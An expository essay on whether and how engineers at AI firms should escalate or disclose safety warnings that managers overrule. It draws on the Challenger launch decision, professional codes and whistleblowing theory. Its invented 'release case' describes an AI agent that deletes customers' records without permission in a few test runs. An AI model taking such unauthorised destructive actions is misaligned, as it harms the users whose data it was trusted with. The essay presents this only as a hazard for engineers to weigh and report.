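# Moral responsibilities of AI engineers whose safety warnings are overruled

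## What happens when a manager overrules an engineer's safety warning

Engineers who build or test an artificial intelligence (AI) system sometimes conclude that it is dangerous and warn a manager, who may decide to go ahead anyway. An overruled engineer has raised a safety concern with someone entitled to decide, and that person has rejected the advice. This raises two moral questions. The first is what duties the engineer now has to the public, to colleagues and to the employer. The second is how much responsibility the engineer bears if harm comes, having foreseen it, given a warning and perhaps kept working.

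Both questions are older than AI, and writers on engineering ethics have worked on them for decades. The case they discuss most often is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The record is unusually full because within weeks investigators questioned nearly everyone who took part in the decision to launch.

### The night before the Challenger launch

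Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor in Utah, made the space shuttle's two solid rocket boosters. Each booster was a stack of segments, and two synthetic-rubber O-rings at each joint had to keep hot gas from leaking out. The joints flexed at ignition, so the rings had to move quickly to keep the gap closed.

Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, had reason to think that cold made the shuttle boosters' O-rings too slow to seal. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, published the evidence in 1986. In January 1985 a shuttle had flown with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch until then. Boisjoly inspected the boosters afterwards and found that gas had blown past the first ring in two joints and turned the grease behind it jet black. Thiokol then ran bench tests. At 100°F a ring kept its contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and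 at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that a joint failure could bring "a catastrophe of the highest order", and asked for a team to work only on this problem. That month NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, put a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring damage, then waived it for every flight that followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this pattern the normalization of deviance.

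On 27 January 1986 the forecast for the next morning's launch was 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers spent the afternoon preparing charts, and at 8:45 that evening, Florida time, they presented them by telephone to NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly wrote in his account, *Telecon Meeting*, that the memory of the 1985 inspection drove him that day. Lund gave the company's conclusion that NASA should not launch below 53°F.

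The NASA managers disliked the recommendation, and some of their objections had substance. They asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". Gas had also blown past the rings on a launch at 75°F, though Boisjoly answered that the soot from the cold flight was much blacker and covered a wider arc. Ground firings of the motor at temperatures as low as 36°F had shown no leak, but Allan McDonald, Thiokol's booster director, pointed out that crews had kept those motors in a heated building until about six hours before the test. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice, which gave Thiokol something close to a veto.

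Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the call and took thirty. They had commercial reasons to please NASA. According to the journalist Howard Berkes, in Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026), the contract was worth $800 million, was up for renewal that year, and carried a $10 million penalty if the boosters delayed a launch. The managers also argued that rings with large pieces cut out of them had still sealed in earlier tests, and that the second ring should hold if the first failed. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, Boisjoly showed them the photographs of the soot again, and each man stopped when he saw that nobody was listening. Lund changed his vote after Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

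Lund told the Rogers Commission that in every earlier review, Thiokol had needed to show that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and nobody could. He did not notice the change until days later.

When Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launch, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed. No one spoke. Brian Russell, one of the Thiokol engineers in the room, told Berkes forty years later that he feels most guilty about this silence and wishes he had said there was a dissenting view. Boisjoly, by contrast, testified in 1986 that he believed he had done all he could. He also said he would never deny managers the right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide for themselves.

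McDonald was in Florida as Thiokol's senior representative. NASA wanted the new recommendation in writing, and McDonald said he would not sign it. Joe Kilminster, a vice president in Utah, signed and faxed it. Thirty years later, in an interview that Berkes quoted in Michigan Public's *Remembering Allan McDonald* (2021), McDonald called his refusal the smartest decision of his life. In sworn testimony to the Rogers Commission, however, he said that before the break in the call he had never stated outright that he opposed the launch, and one of his remarks about the second O-ring struck some listeners as support for it. He rejected press reports that his supervisor had overruled him, saying he had chosen not to sign because he thought the decision belonged to the engineers who knew the data best. Mulloy knew of no request that McDonald sign anything. Two weeks earlier, in a closed session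 of the commission, McDonald had said of his company, "We did change our mind afterwards."

McDonald and Mulloy agree that McDonald kept arguing after the call ended. He gave the NASA managers three reasons to cancel the launch: the cold O-rings, ice on the launch pad, and seas too rough for the ships that recovered the boosters. By his own account, he warned them that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry, and they replied that these matters were not his problem but that they would pass on his concerns. Around midnight Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, and they discussed the ships and the ice. Mulloy did not mention the O-rings, which he regarded as an issue settled at his own level.

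The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at NASA's urging, against the views of its engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer." It also found that four top officials, among them Aldrich and the launch director, had never heard of the engineers' objections, and that with all the facts they would very probably not have launched. The officials' testimony that they would have stopped the launch calls for some caution, because after seven deaths they had every reason to believe it of themselves. Still, the finding weakens Boisjoly's claim to Berkes in 1987 that he could have done nothing further because "we were talking to the right people." He was partly correct, since Hardy and Mulloy could have stopped the launch, but so could other people whom nobody had told. Boisjoly's colleague Bob Ebeling drew the opposite lesson, saying "I should have done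 more" within weeks of the accident.

Later arguments also refer to what the engineers did next. At a closed hearing on 10 February, McDonald heard a NASA official describe the call without mentioning the engineers' opposition, and stood up to correct him. Thiokol had ordered Boisjoly and Ebeling not to talk publicly, but they described the call to reporters on condition of anonymity. Thiokol demoted McDonald in retaliation, punishing him for raising a concern. After members of Congress threatened the company's NASA contracts, Thiokol promoted him and put him in charge of redesigning the joint.

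### Whistleblowing, voice and exit

People often call all of these men whistleblowers, but the word covers several different acts. *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), by the management scholars Near and Miceli, gives the definition that researchers use most. It defines whistleblowing as disclosure by current or former members of an organisation of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers", to people or organisations that may be able to do something about it. In their account, the whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice directly. Some whistleblowers hold jobs, such as internal auditor, that officially require them to report what they find, but they may still come under pressure to keep quiet. A safety tester at an AI company is in much the same position.

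The definition does not limit whistleblowing to complaints made outside the organisation. Other scholars had argued that only a complaint to an outsider counts. Near and Miceli included internal complaints because going around the chain of command challenges managers' authority in a similar way, and they left the question of how much the two differ to future studies. Some writers use separate terms. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* reserves "external whistle blowing" for going to the press or a government agency. The difference also matters morally, because an engineer who writes to a newspaper has probably broken a confidence, while one who writes to the chief executive has not. So it helps to say each time whether whistleblowing is internal or external.

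Near and Miceli also placed whistleblowing within a scheme that the economist Albert Hirschman described in 1970. When an organisation is going wrong, people can use voice, which means complaining in the hope of changing it, or exit, which means leaving. Whistleblowing is a form of voice. An engineer can combine the two by resigning and then speaking publicly, but resigning can also make voice less effective, because the engineer no longer attends the meeting where the next decision is made.

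### What an overruled engineer can do

After the manager has decided, the engineer has roughly six options, listed here from the smallest break with the employer to the largest.

1. Comply. The engineer does the work as directed and says no more about it. Thiokol's engineers ended the night this way when nobody answered NASA's last question, though some of them had argued for hours before that.
2. Object in writing. The engineer records the danger, the evidence and the recommendation where others can find them, as Boisjoly did in July 1985. Wording counts. On the morning of the launch Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, was worried about ice on the pad and told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight. NASA's managers did not take that as a "no", and the Rogers Commission judged the message ambiguous.
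3. Go over the manager's head. The engineer takes the concern to someone more senior, or to an internal safety board. NASA had asked all parties to contact Aldrich or his superior with any objection to launching in that weather, and some ten hours remained before the scheduled liftoff. No one from Thiokol made the call. The engineers in Utah may not have known that they could.
4. Refuse to take part. The engineer stays in the job but will not sign, run or ship the system. McDonald's refusal is the standard example, and it also shows the limit of this course: another man signed within the hour and the launch went ahead.
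5. Resign. This is Hirschman's exit. An engineer can leave silently or give reasons, and only the second kind of departure tells anyone about the danger.
6. Disclose externally. The engineer gives information to a regulator, the press or the public without the employer's permission. Boisjoly and Ebeling did this, but three weeks after the crew had died.

Objecting in writing and appealing to the manager's superiors are both forms of internal dissent. Most employers claim to welcome it, but an engineer who continues to dissent after a firm decision may be penalized.

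The order of these steps is a poor guide to how much good each one does. An engineer who resigns silently loses a salary and may protect nobody, while a clear memo to the right executive takes an hour and might stop a release. Engineers also don't have to take the steps in sequence. When the danger is close, there may be no time for the early ones, and an engineer can take several at once, as McDonald did when he refused to sign and kept arguing on the same night.

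### The release case

Challenger is an imperfect test of moral theories because everyone knows how it ended, which makes the engineers' judgment look more certain than it was at the time. An invented example, the release case, avoids this problem.

Suppose a company plans to release an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, in ten days. The agent will have access to business customers' files. An engineer on the testing team has run it 400 times on simulated jobs, and in 3 of those runs it deleted a customer's records without permission. The engineer reports the result and recommends a delay. The manager, who has the authority to decide, reads the report, replies that the tests are unrealistic, and approves the release.

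The agent failed in 3 of 400 test runs, an observed failure rate of 0.75%. With so few failures, the true rate on these tests could be a good deal lower or higher, and a confidence interval shows by how much. The exact 95% interval, called the Clopper–Pearson interval, comes from two calculations. Let X be the number of failures in 400 independent runs, each of which fails with probability p.

- The lower limit is the value of p at which three or more failures would turn up only 2.5% of the time: P(X ≥ 3) = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.15%.
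- The upper limit is the value of p at which three or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time: P(X ≤ 3) = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 2.2%.

So the result fits a rate anywhere from about one run in 650 to about one in 46. If customers ran the agent 10,000 times a week and it behaved as it did in testing, it would make between about 15 and 220 wrongful deletions a week. An engineer thinking of the 220 and a manager thinking of the 15 can read the same report, make no mistake in arithmetic, and disagree about whether to ship.

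The manager objects that the tests are unrealistic. The interval can't settle this, because it accounts only for chance variation within these 400 tests, not for how closely they resemble real use. But the objection doesn't by itself favour release, because the real rate could be lower or higher than 0.75%. It could be lower if the testers wrote jobs that were especially likely to lead an agent to delete things, or higher if the simulated files were cleaner than real ones and the instructions clearer.

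More testing would help with only part of this. If ten times as many runs showed the same failure rate (30 deletions in 4,000), the interval would narrow to roughly 0.5% to 1.1%. Replaying real customers' jobs on copies of their files would address the manager's point directly but might take longer than ten days. Testing can't prove the agent safe, because even a fresh set of 400 runs with no deletions would be consistent with a true rate as high as 0.9%. Whoever has to prove their case will probably lose, as Lund found, so it matters a good deal whether the company asks the engineer to show that the agent is dangerous or the manager to show that it is safe enough.

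It is also unclear how serious a deletion would be. A customer with good backups would have a bad afternoon, but one without them could go out of business. And it is not obvious that the manager is doing anything wrong. Under Near and Miceli's definition, an engineer who took the test results to a regulator would be a whistleblower only if the engineer believed that the release was illegal, immoral or illegitimate. Ordinary disagreement about risk, or dislike of a decision that the organisation was entitled to make, would not be enough. Engineers commonly use the word more broadly, to cover disclosing a danger as well as a wrong, and that sense suits this case better.

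### How AI differs from older engineering

The engineer in the release case resembles Boisjoly in many ways. Some differences weaken the engineer's position, but they are easy to overstate.

Most AI developers hold no licence. In much of the world, a building cannot go up until a licensed engineer approves the drawings, and the law gives that engineer the power to refuse. A professional body can also discipline an engineer who approves something unsafe, which the engineer can point out to a manager who insists. An AI developer who refuses to ship has only the authority that the company chooses to give, and professional codes, where they apply at all, mostly bind people who chose to join the body that wrote them. This contrast is with civil engineering more than with engineering in general, since many American engineers in manufacturing also work without a licence because state laws commonly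 exempt them.

AI systems fail with some probability, and often nobody can explain a particular failure. Chance played a part in the Challenger disaster too. At the hearings, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints had held even on the fatal flight, so a prediction that all of them would fail would have been wrong. But Boisjoly could explain the mechanism. Cold stiffens the rubber, so the seal moves slowly and lets gas through. The engineer in the release case has only a count of three incidents. Without knowing why the agent deleted those records, the engineer can't say which customers are at risk or whether a proposed fix would work. A launch also either kills its crew or doesn't, whereas a released agent may do small damage to many people over months. The company can usually withdraw the agent, which supports the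 manager's side, although withdrawal won't bring back deleted files.

Confidentiality also limits what an overruled engineer can do. The test logs sit on the company's servers and may contain customers' data and trade secrets, and the engineer has probably signed an agreement not to share them. Thiokol also told its engineers to keep quiet, but a presidential commission put them under oath after the Challenger accident. An AI system that causes scattered losses may not lead to such an inquiry. Outsiders can test a product once it is on sale, but before release they usually cannot check a warning without the company's help. An engineer who goes to the press without the logs is therefore easy to dismiss, but sharing them may break a contract.

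Finally, a rival may release first. Thiokol faced a similar worry in July 1985, when Boisjoly warned in a memo that NASA might give the booster contract to a competitor if the company failed to fix the joint. Competition was a reason for Thiokol to solve the problem, but in the release case it can be a reason to ignore it. If another company is about to sell a similar agent that its staff tested less carefully, the manager can argue that a delay would cost the company money without making customers safer. The engineer may be unable to check this, since the rival's test results are also confidential.

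## Duties under professional codes and the standard theory of whistleblowing

Engineering societies have tried to set out what a member should do when an employer rejects a safety warning. Their codes put public safety first, but they differ on whether telling a manager is enough.

### What the codes require

The most direct rule comes from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American society for licensed engineers. When someone overrules an engineer's judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". NSPE (2018) advised that an engineer it called Cole should first pursue the concern inside the company and then, if that failed, notify public officials. The right official is easy to identify for an unsafe bridge, but may be harder to identify for an AI agent that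 deletes business records.

The NSPE code also forbids engineers to reveal an employer's information without consent, except where the law or the code itself authorises or requires it. An engineer who notifies an authority after a manager's refusal seems to fall within this exception. A separate rule against disclosing confidential technical processes has no exception, and the drafters did not explain how to reconcile the two rules. The sensible reading is that the exception applies to both, since otherwise engineers could rarely carry out the duty to notify.

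Another NSPE rule forbids engineers to complete, sign or seal plans that fall short of applicable engineering standards. If the employer insists, they must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project. This rule is less useful to an AI developer because it applies only where a standard exists. In the release case, no standard sets how many wrongful deletions in 400 runs are too many.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted its current code in 2018 and wrote it with software in mind. Its definition of harm includes the unjustified destruction of information, so the release case qualifies. Members must report any sign that a system could cause harm. If those in charge fail to respond, "it may be necessary to 'blow the whistle'", which is much weaker than NSPE's "shall notify". ACM also warns that "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful" and tells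 members to assess the situation carefully before reporting anything.

ACM's previous code, from 1992, had a similar passage but limited the duty to dangers that might cause serious personal or social damage. The 2018 code dropped "serious", which lowered the threshold for reporting, and kept the caution about misguided reports. A member who has seen three deletions clearly has signs of a risk, but has to judge whether reporting it outside the company would be misguided.

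Under the ACM code, members should also take extraordinary care with machine learning systems. When nobody can reliably predict a system's risks, its developers should reassess them frequently while it is in use, or not deploy it. If the manager won't accept a delay, the engineer could therefore propose releasing the agent to a few customers who have good backups and counting the deletions every week. The code's confidentiality rule has an exception for evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's own rules or the code, but members should disclose such evidence only to appropriate authorities. An engineer might rely on this exception to show test logs to a regulator, but it would not cover giving them to a newspaper.

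Members of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) agree to "disclose promptly" anything that might endanger the public or the environment. The code has no clause on being overruled and does not specify who should receive the disclosure, so an engineer who has told the manager could fairly claim to have complied. Members also agree to be honest and realistic in estimates based on data, which in the release case means reporting the whole range of 0.15% to 2.2%, not just the alarming end. They also agree not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation, which would bind the manager if the manager is a member.

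Professional societies have limited power to help engineers who follow their codes. Salvador Castro, a medical electronics engineer at Air-Shields, found a dangerous flaw in one of the company's infant incubators. The flaw would have been cheap to fix, but the company did not fix it, and fired Castro after he threatened to tell the US Food and Drug Administration. As *Engineering Ethics* recounts, an IEEE society investigated, gave Castro an award in 2001, and promised to file a brief supporting his wrongful dismissal claim, but none of this could give him his job back.

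### Danger and waste in NSPE's Case 82-5

The rule about overruled engineers covers danger to life or property. In Case 82-5, NSPE's ethics board considered a complaint that involved neither. An engineer who reviewed subcontractors' plans at a large defence contractor wrote memos urging management to reject one subcontractor's work because it would cause excessive cost and delay. Management disagreed. After more memos, it put a critical note in the engineer's file, then imposed three months' probation and threatened dismissal. The engineer kept objecting, and asked the board whether there was an obligation, or at least a right, to continue.

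The board had two precedents. In Case 65-12, it held that engineers who believed a product was unsafe were justified in refusing to work on it, though they would probably lose their jobs. In Case 61-10, engineers had objected to the redesign of a commercial product that raised no question of safety, and the board held that the redesign was a business decision they had no ethical grounds to dispute. The defence engineer's case, Case 82-5, put nobody in danger but involved public money, and the board thought that public welfare could include how the government spends it. It concluded that the engineer had no duty to continue the campaign or report to the authorities, but had "an ethical right to do so as a matter of personal conscience." In a later ruling, reproduced in TU Delft's *NSPE Verdict*, the board stressed that Case 82-5 had not directly involved public safety.

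So the board recognised a duty to report danger and only a right to report waste. The distinction is sound, since a duty that could end someone's career needs a strong reason. But it settles less than it seems to, because the two sides in a real dispute will describe the same facts differently. The manager in the release case could say that an agent which occasionally loses files is an imperfect product, like the one in Case 61-10. The engineer could reply that customers' records are property, that the agent endangers them, and that the duty to notify applies. The engineer has the better argument on the wording of the code. But the board mentioned only public health, safety and welfare in its own summary in Case 82-5, and a handful of businesses losing files is a borderline case under that summary.

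### Developers who never joined

Many AI developers belong to none of these societies. NSPE says its members must try to live up to its code. IEEE members agree to its code when they join (*Ethical Guidelines & Policies*), and IEEE takes complaints about members, staff and people taking part in its activities (*Ethics Reporting Line FAQ*, 2021). ACM wrote its code to guide all computing professionals, including students and anyone who uses computing "in an impactful way", but it requires commitment only from members and can discipline only them.

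If a code binds engineers because they promised to follow it, it binds only those who made the promise. Non-members may still have most of the same duties, because if it is wrong to stay silent while a product you tested injures people, it is wrong whether or not a professional society has said so. *Ethics and the organizational person*, a 1991 paper on the duties of engineers in large organisations, argues that engineers have the same responsibilities as any other employee in a similar position. On that view, the codes are useful as evidence of what experienced practitioners think such an employee owes, but they carry less authority on procedure, such as which official to notify.

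A developer who never joined ACM has almost certainly signed a confidentiality agreement with the employer, but has not promised to blow the whistle when leaders fail to act. The developer's duty to the public therefore has to rest on argument rather than on an explicit promise.

### De George's five conditions

Most later writers start from an argument by the business ethicist Richard De George, now known as the standard theory. De George developed it while discussing the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. He asked when Ford's engineers should have gone to the public. His theory has five conditions.

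1. The product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The engineer has reported the danger to the immediate superior, made the objection clear, and concluded that the superior will do nothing effective.
3. The engineer has exhausted the channels inside the company, up to the board of directors.
4. The engineer has evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the engineer is right and the company wrong.
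5. The engineer has good reason to think that going public will prevent the harm at reasonable cost.

If the first three hold, external disclosure is permissible. If all five hold, it is obligatory.

Some versions of the conditions are stricter than others. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes an early version that De George offered as a rule of thumb. It requires that the engineer already have documented evidence and that there be "strong evidence" that publicity will prevent the harm. In the version in TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, it is enough that the engineer could obtain the evidence and that publicity would probably work. The engineer also needs to use only as many internal channels as is reasonable given the danger to others and to the engineer's own safety. Only this version includes the phrase about reasonable cost.

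In the words that Lee quotes, engineers are permitted to go public *if* the first three conditions are met. This makes the three sufficient for permission, but leaves open whether someone who skipped one might be justified on other grounds. De George holds that the last two "have to be fulfilled" for an obligation, which makes them necessary. TU Delft also treats the internal steps as necessary, teaching that engineers must try to resolve the matter internally before they may take it outside. Many readers assume that De George held this view too.

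### Where the release case stalls

At 10,000 runs a week, the test results imply about 15 to 220 wrongful deletions. If one affected customer in ten had no usable backup, about 1.5 to 22 customers a week would permanently lose records. This harm is less severe than a car fire, but most people would call it serious and considerable, at least towards the top of the range.

The second condition holds, since the engineer recommended a delay in plain terms and the manager rejected it.

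The third condition does not hold yet, because the engineer has told only one person. Ten days is enough to write to an executive and to a safety board if the company has one, and the engineer can write to both on the same day. If an executive replies on the eighth day that the matter is under review, the strict wording means the engineer must keep waiting while the agent ships, whereas the gentler wording lets the engineer go outside the company, having done what the time allowed. Thiokol's engineers never called the shuttle programme manager, so they still had a step to take on either reading.

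The case does not clearly meet the fourth condition. An impartial observer would accept that the agent sometimes deletes records in simulated jobs, but De George also requires the observer to agree that the company is wrong to release it. The observer would want to know how realistic the tests were, how many customers keep backups, what the agent is worth to them and how quickly the company could withdraw it. The engineer can answer few of these questions, so an observer who fully believed the test report could still be unsure whether releasing the agent is wrong.

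The fifth condition is no easier to meet. Customers who read about the deletions might wait for a fix, or the company might announce that a disgruntled employee had misunderstood a test. The engineer would likely lose their job and might be sued over the confidentiality agreement.

Under the standard theory, an engineer who has tried the internal channels may go public but is not obliged to. The NSPE rule creates a duty without any test of convincing evidence or likely success. The two are compatible because the NSPE rule concerns reports to an authority that can investigate, while De George is writing about disclosure to the public. An engineer could therefore be obliged to tell a regulator but only permitted to tell a journalist.

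More troublingly, the company has a good deal of control over whether the obligation arises. If the manager declines to order more realistic tests, the engineer's evidence stays weak and the fourth condition stays unmet. The fifth condition is also harder to meet if the company is known for ignoring bad publicity. The philosopher Michael Davis has objected to the theory on other grounds, chiefly that it overlooks the whistleblower's own part in the wrong.

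### Confidentiality and loyalty

De George's conditions presuppose that going public needs to be justified. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, notes that writers often treat whistleblowing as wrong pro tanto, meaning that there is a moral reason against it even when other reasons outweigh it. The reasons usually given are the employee's promise of confidentiality and duty of loyalty.

The promise is the stronger of the two. The employer gave the engineer access to its systems because of it, and in the release case it also protects the customers, whose data may be in the logs. Still, few people think that a promise to one party can oblige someone to hide a danger from another who had no say in it. The promise therefore limits what the engineer may disclose about the danger. The engineer can protect customers by disclosing that the agent deleted records in 3 of 400 runs, without releasing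 the logs. NSPE lets members express technical opinions in public when these rest on knowledge of the facts, so an engineer could also warn in general terms that agents with access to files sometimes delete them, without naming a company. That would break no confidence, but it would be much less useful to this company's customers.

The philosopher Sissela Bok counted loyalty among the three elements of whistleblowing, with dissent and accusation, and compared whistleblowers to referees who blow the whistle on their own team. Bok still accepts whistleblowing as a last alternative, because of its "destructive side effects", in a passage that Kumar and Santoro quote in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*. The passage allows an employee to skip the regular channels in three situations: when they don't apply to the problem, when there is no time, or when the institution would use the delay to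 silence the employee. An engineer ten days from a release might well argue that there is no time for the regular channels.

Ronald Duska, another philosopher, denies that anyone can owe loyalty to a company. In his view, loyalty belongs to relationships in which people make sacrifices for each other without expecting a reward, as in a family or a friendship. A company employs people to make money and will dismiss them when employing them stops being profitable, so managers who appeal to loyalty are asking for a devotion that the company won't return. Duska also distrusts the comparison with a team, because a business can hurt people who never chose to take part in it, whereas a game mainly affects those who chose to play.

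This is persuasive about the company but less so about the people in it. The engineer's colleagues may have covered for one another during illness and worked weekends together, and some could lose their jobs in a scandal. Kumar and Santoro mention this tie to colleagues separately from the tie to the organisation. They also list several positions between Bok's and Duska's. Norman Bowie thinks employees have a duty of loyalty that graver duties can override, so a justified whistleblower is still disloyal. Robert Larmer and John Corvino see no conflict between loyalty and whistleblowing. Wim Vandekerckhove and Ronald Commers hold that an employee can be loyal to the organisation's stated aims. This view would suit an engineer whose employer is breaking a published safety promise.

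This dispute matters less to the release case than the amount written about it suggests. The confidentiality agreement still binds the engineer if Duska is right, because people must keep contracts with strangers too, and a serious enough danger outweighs loyalty even if Bowie is right. Both can also agree that the engineer should raise the concern inside the company first, since an executive can stop a release faster than a newspaper can and colleagues may spot a mistake in the tests.

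### Reporting as part of the job

The political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola think the debate has concentrated too much on the lone dissenter. In *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019), they sort the existing views into two families. On the "Extrema Ratio" view, whistleblowing is an extraordinary act of individual conscience and a last resort. On the "Deontic" view, it is an ordinary duty that members of an organisation carry out to keep it able to correct itself. In their book *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2018), they argue that whistleblowing is a duty when it is part of an institution's practices of accountability, but that as personal dissent it is at most praiseworthy.

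An organisation gives the holder of an office powers for a purpose, and the holder must be able to explain to the other members how they use those powers to serve that purpose. Ceva and Mokrosinska (2020) call these obligations office accountability and institutional answerability. Each member sees only part of the work, so no member alone can keep the organisation to its purpose, and all of them share the task of noticing when it goes wrong. Bocchiola and Ceva conclude in *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within* that members should be the main overseers of what their institution does, and that reporting wrongs is a duty of their position.

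This describes a safety tester fairly well. In the release case, the company created the job so that somebody would find dangers before customers did. Reporting three deletions was therefore part of the job rather than an act of rebellion, and so would be taking them to an executive after the manager refused to act. The manager has duties too. The manager gave a reason, that the tests are unrealistic, but an accountable manager should also be able to explain how they are unrealistic and why that makes the agent safer. The view also eases the worry Boot raises that the personal risks make whistleblowing a sacrifice beyond the call of duty. If reporting is routine, the organisation should ensure that it carries little risk for the employee.

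One remaining difficulty is that Ceva and Bocchiola's main examples are government whistleblowers, such as Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, and a public office has a public purpose. A software company's purpose is whatever its owners choose within the law. The duty of office can require an engineer to raise a warning with more senior people in the company, but it can require disclosure outside the company only if we also assume that the company is answerable to the people it affects. A second difficulty is that office-holders differ in power. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption*, a reply to related work by Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti, argues that disclosure should stay a last resort and that members of a hierarchy differ in how much they can do about a wrong. It would be odd, for example, to expect the same of a junior tester and a vice president,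 though both hold an office.

### Permission without proof

Manohar Kumar and Daniele Santoro start from what the whistleblower communicates. They wrote about the disclosure of government secrets, but much of their proposal also applies to AI engineers. They set three conditions for a justified disclosure. First, the content must be as informative as possible for its audience and include nothing that the discloser knows to be false or lacks adequate evidence for. Second, the discloser must have the right kind of intent. Third, the matter must be of public interest.

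An engineer can meet the condition on content by claiming only what the evidence supports. The warning "This agent will ruin your business" would not meet it. The engineer could instead say, "The agent deleted records in 3 of 400 simulated jobs, the company considers the tests unrealistic, and it is releasing the agent anyway," because the engineer knows each part to be true. De George's fourth condition requires evidence that the company is wrong, whereas Kumar and Santoro require evidence only for what the engineer asserts.

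Under Kumar and Santoro's test of intent, a disclosure passes if the whistleblower expects it to harm them more than it benefits them. The engineer in the release case would pass easily, unless a rival had offered them a job in return for the story. Oddly, the test makes disclosures harder to justify when whistleblowers are protected or rewarded. They concede that the test is not enough by itself, since a selfish person may expose a real crime and a noble one may take risks for nothing.

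The release case fits the public interest condition least well. Kumar and Santoro have in mind an injustice or a violation of civil or political rights that the victims don't know about. Customers don't know about the deletions, but a product defect is not obviously a violation of their rights. It comes closer to one if the company tells them that the agent is safe despite having test results that suggest otherwise.

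Kumar and Santoro also defend anonymous disclosure where the law does not adequately protect whistleblowers, whereas De George and others accept only open disclosure. Readers can check evidence without knowing who supplied it, as the philosopher Frederick Elliston had argued. But a tester on a small team may not stay anonymous for long, because only a few people will have seen the results.

### How much evidence is enough

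People who apply the standard theory to AI often complain that De George asks for proof nobody can have until the harm has happened. This is true for some limits on the failure rate but not for others. Suppose everyone at the company had agreed beforehand that one wrongful deletion in 1,000 runs would be too many. At exactly that rate, three or more deletions would turn up in 400 runs only about 0.8% of the time, so these tests give the engineer strong evidence that the agent is worse than the limit. If the agreed limit were one in 200, an agent exactly at the limit would produce three or more deletions about 32% of the time, and the same result would prove very little. Whether the evidence would convince an impartial observer therefore depends on the limit, and in the release case nobody has set one.

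The complaint is stronger for rare and severe failures. If an agent did something disastrous once in 100,000 runs, a test of 400 runs would have about a 0.4% chance of showing it. An engineer who feared such a failure would have to argue from how the system works, and with current AI systems that argument is often speculative. Boisjoly had better evidence, including a mechanism, bench tests and photographs of soot, but he still could not quantify the danger. Under De George's fourth condition, it is doubtful that even he was obliged to go public the night before the launch.

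The political theorist Rahul Sagar would see this as a reason for restraint. As Kumar and Santoro report his argument, a leaker never knows the full context of a decision or all the effects of revealing it, and so should leave the decision to those in charge. The engineer may indeed not know, for example, that the manager has already arranged for the agent to keep a copy of every file it touches. But an engineer can ask about that before taking the concern elsewhere. Kumar and Santoro also answer that every choice under uncertainty has the same defect, so Sagar's standard would rule out all disclosure. They would require the evidence to be truthful but not complete.

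Defenders of a high standard reply, with good reason, that if bare suspicion were enough, engineers who had simply lost an argument could accuse their managers of recklessness, and some of them would be wrong. A false alarm can damage colleagues' reputations and keep a useful product from people who need it, and after several false alarms people stop listening. The professional societies all recognise this danger. ACM warns against misguided reports, and IEEE members promise not to injure others by false or malicious actions. In a case about an engineer who had contacted a federal agency, NSPE's ethics board reminded engineers to act with fairness and balance and to recognise the business and technical issues that employers face.

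The reply justifies a high standard for accusations and a much lower one for requests to investigate. A safety board or regulator with access to the logs can check a worrying result before anyone suffers for it, so three unexplained deletions are ample reason to report to one. A public claim that the manager acted recklessly harms the manager immediately, and the engineer in the release case lacks the evidence for it. De George's fourth condition is therefore a reasonable test for the public claim but far too strict for the report. Where no outside body can inspect the logs, an engineer who has exhausted internal channels can still state publicly what the tests found, without saying that the company was wrong.

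## Shared responsibility and complicity after being overruled

An engineer may still share responsibility when a manager hears their warning and goes ahead, even though the engineer had no authority to make that decision. Companies pay managers to weigh technical advice against cost, timing and what customers want, and an engineer who has objected has done what the job requires.

Boisjoly agreed with part of this. He defended the managers' right to decide but still felt responsible. "I bore the burden of guilt because I hadn't done more to stop it," he told the Associated Press in 1988, according to Chapman University's *The Whistle Blowers* (2013). But people can feel guilty without being to blame. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that a bystander does not, and we would think less of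 him if he didn't. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. Whether Boisjoly was also to blame depends on what he knew and what he could have done.

### Blame for what happened and responsibility for what to do next

People use "responsible" both for someone who deserves blame for a past harm and for someone who ought to act now. A lifeguard who has just come on shift is not to blame for a swimmer who was already in trouble, but still has to attempt a rescue.

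Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually tied blame to two conditions. The knowledge condition is that the person knew what they were doing and what might follow, or should have known. The control condition is that they could have acted otherwise and nobody forced them. In the release case, the engineer plainly meets the knowledge condition, since they wrote the report on the three deletions. They only partly meet the control condition, because they could not stop the release but could decide how clearly to write the report, whom else to send it to and whether to help with the launch. So it would be unfair to blame them for the release itself, but they can fairly be blamed for not writing to an executive in the ten days available.

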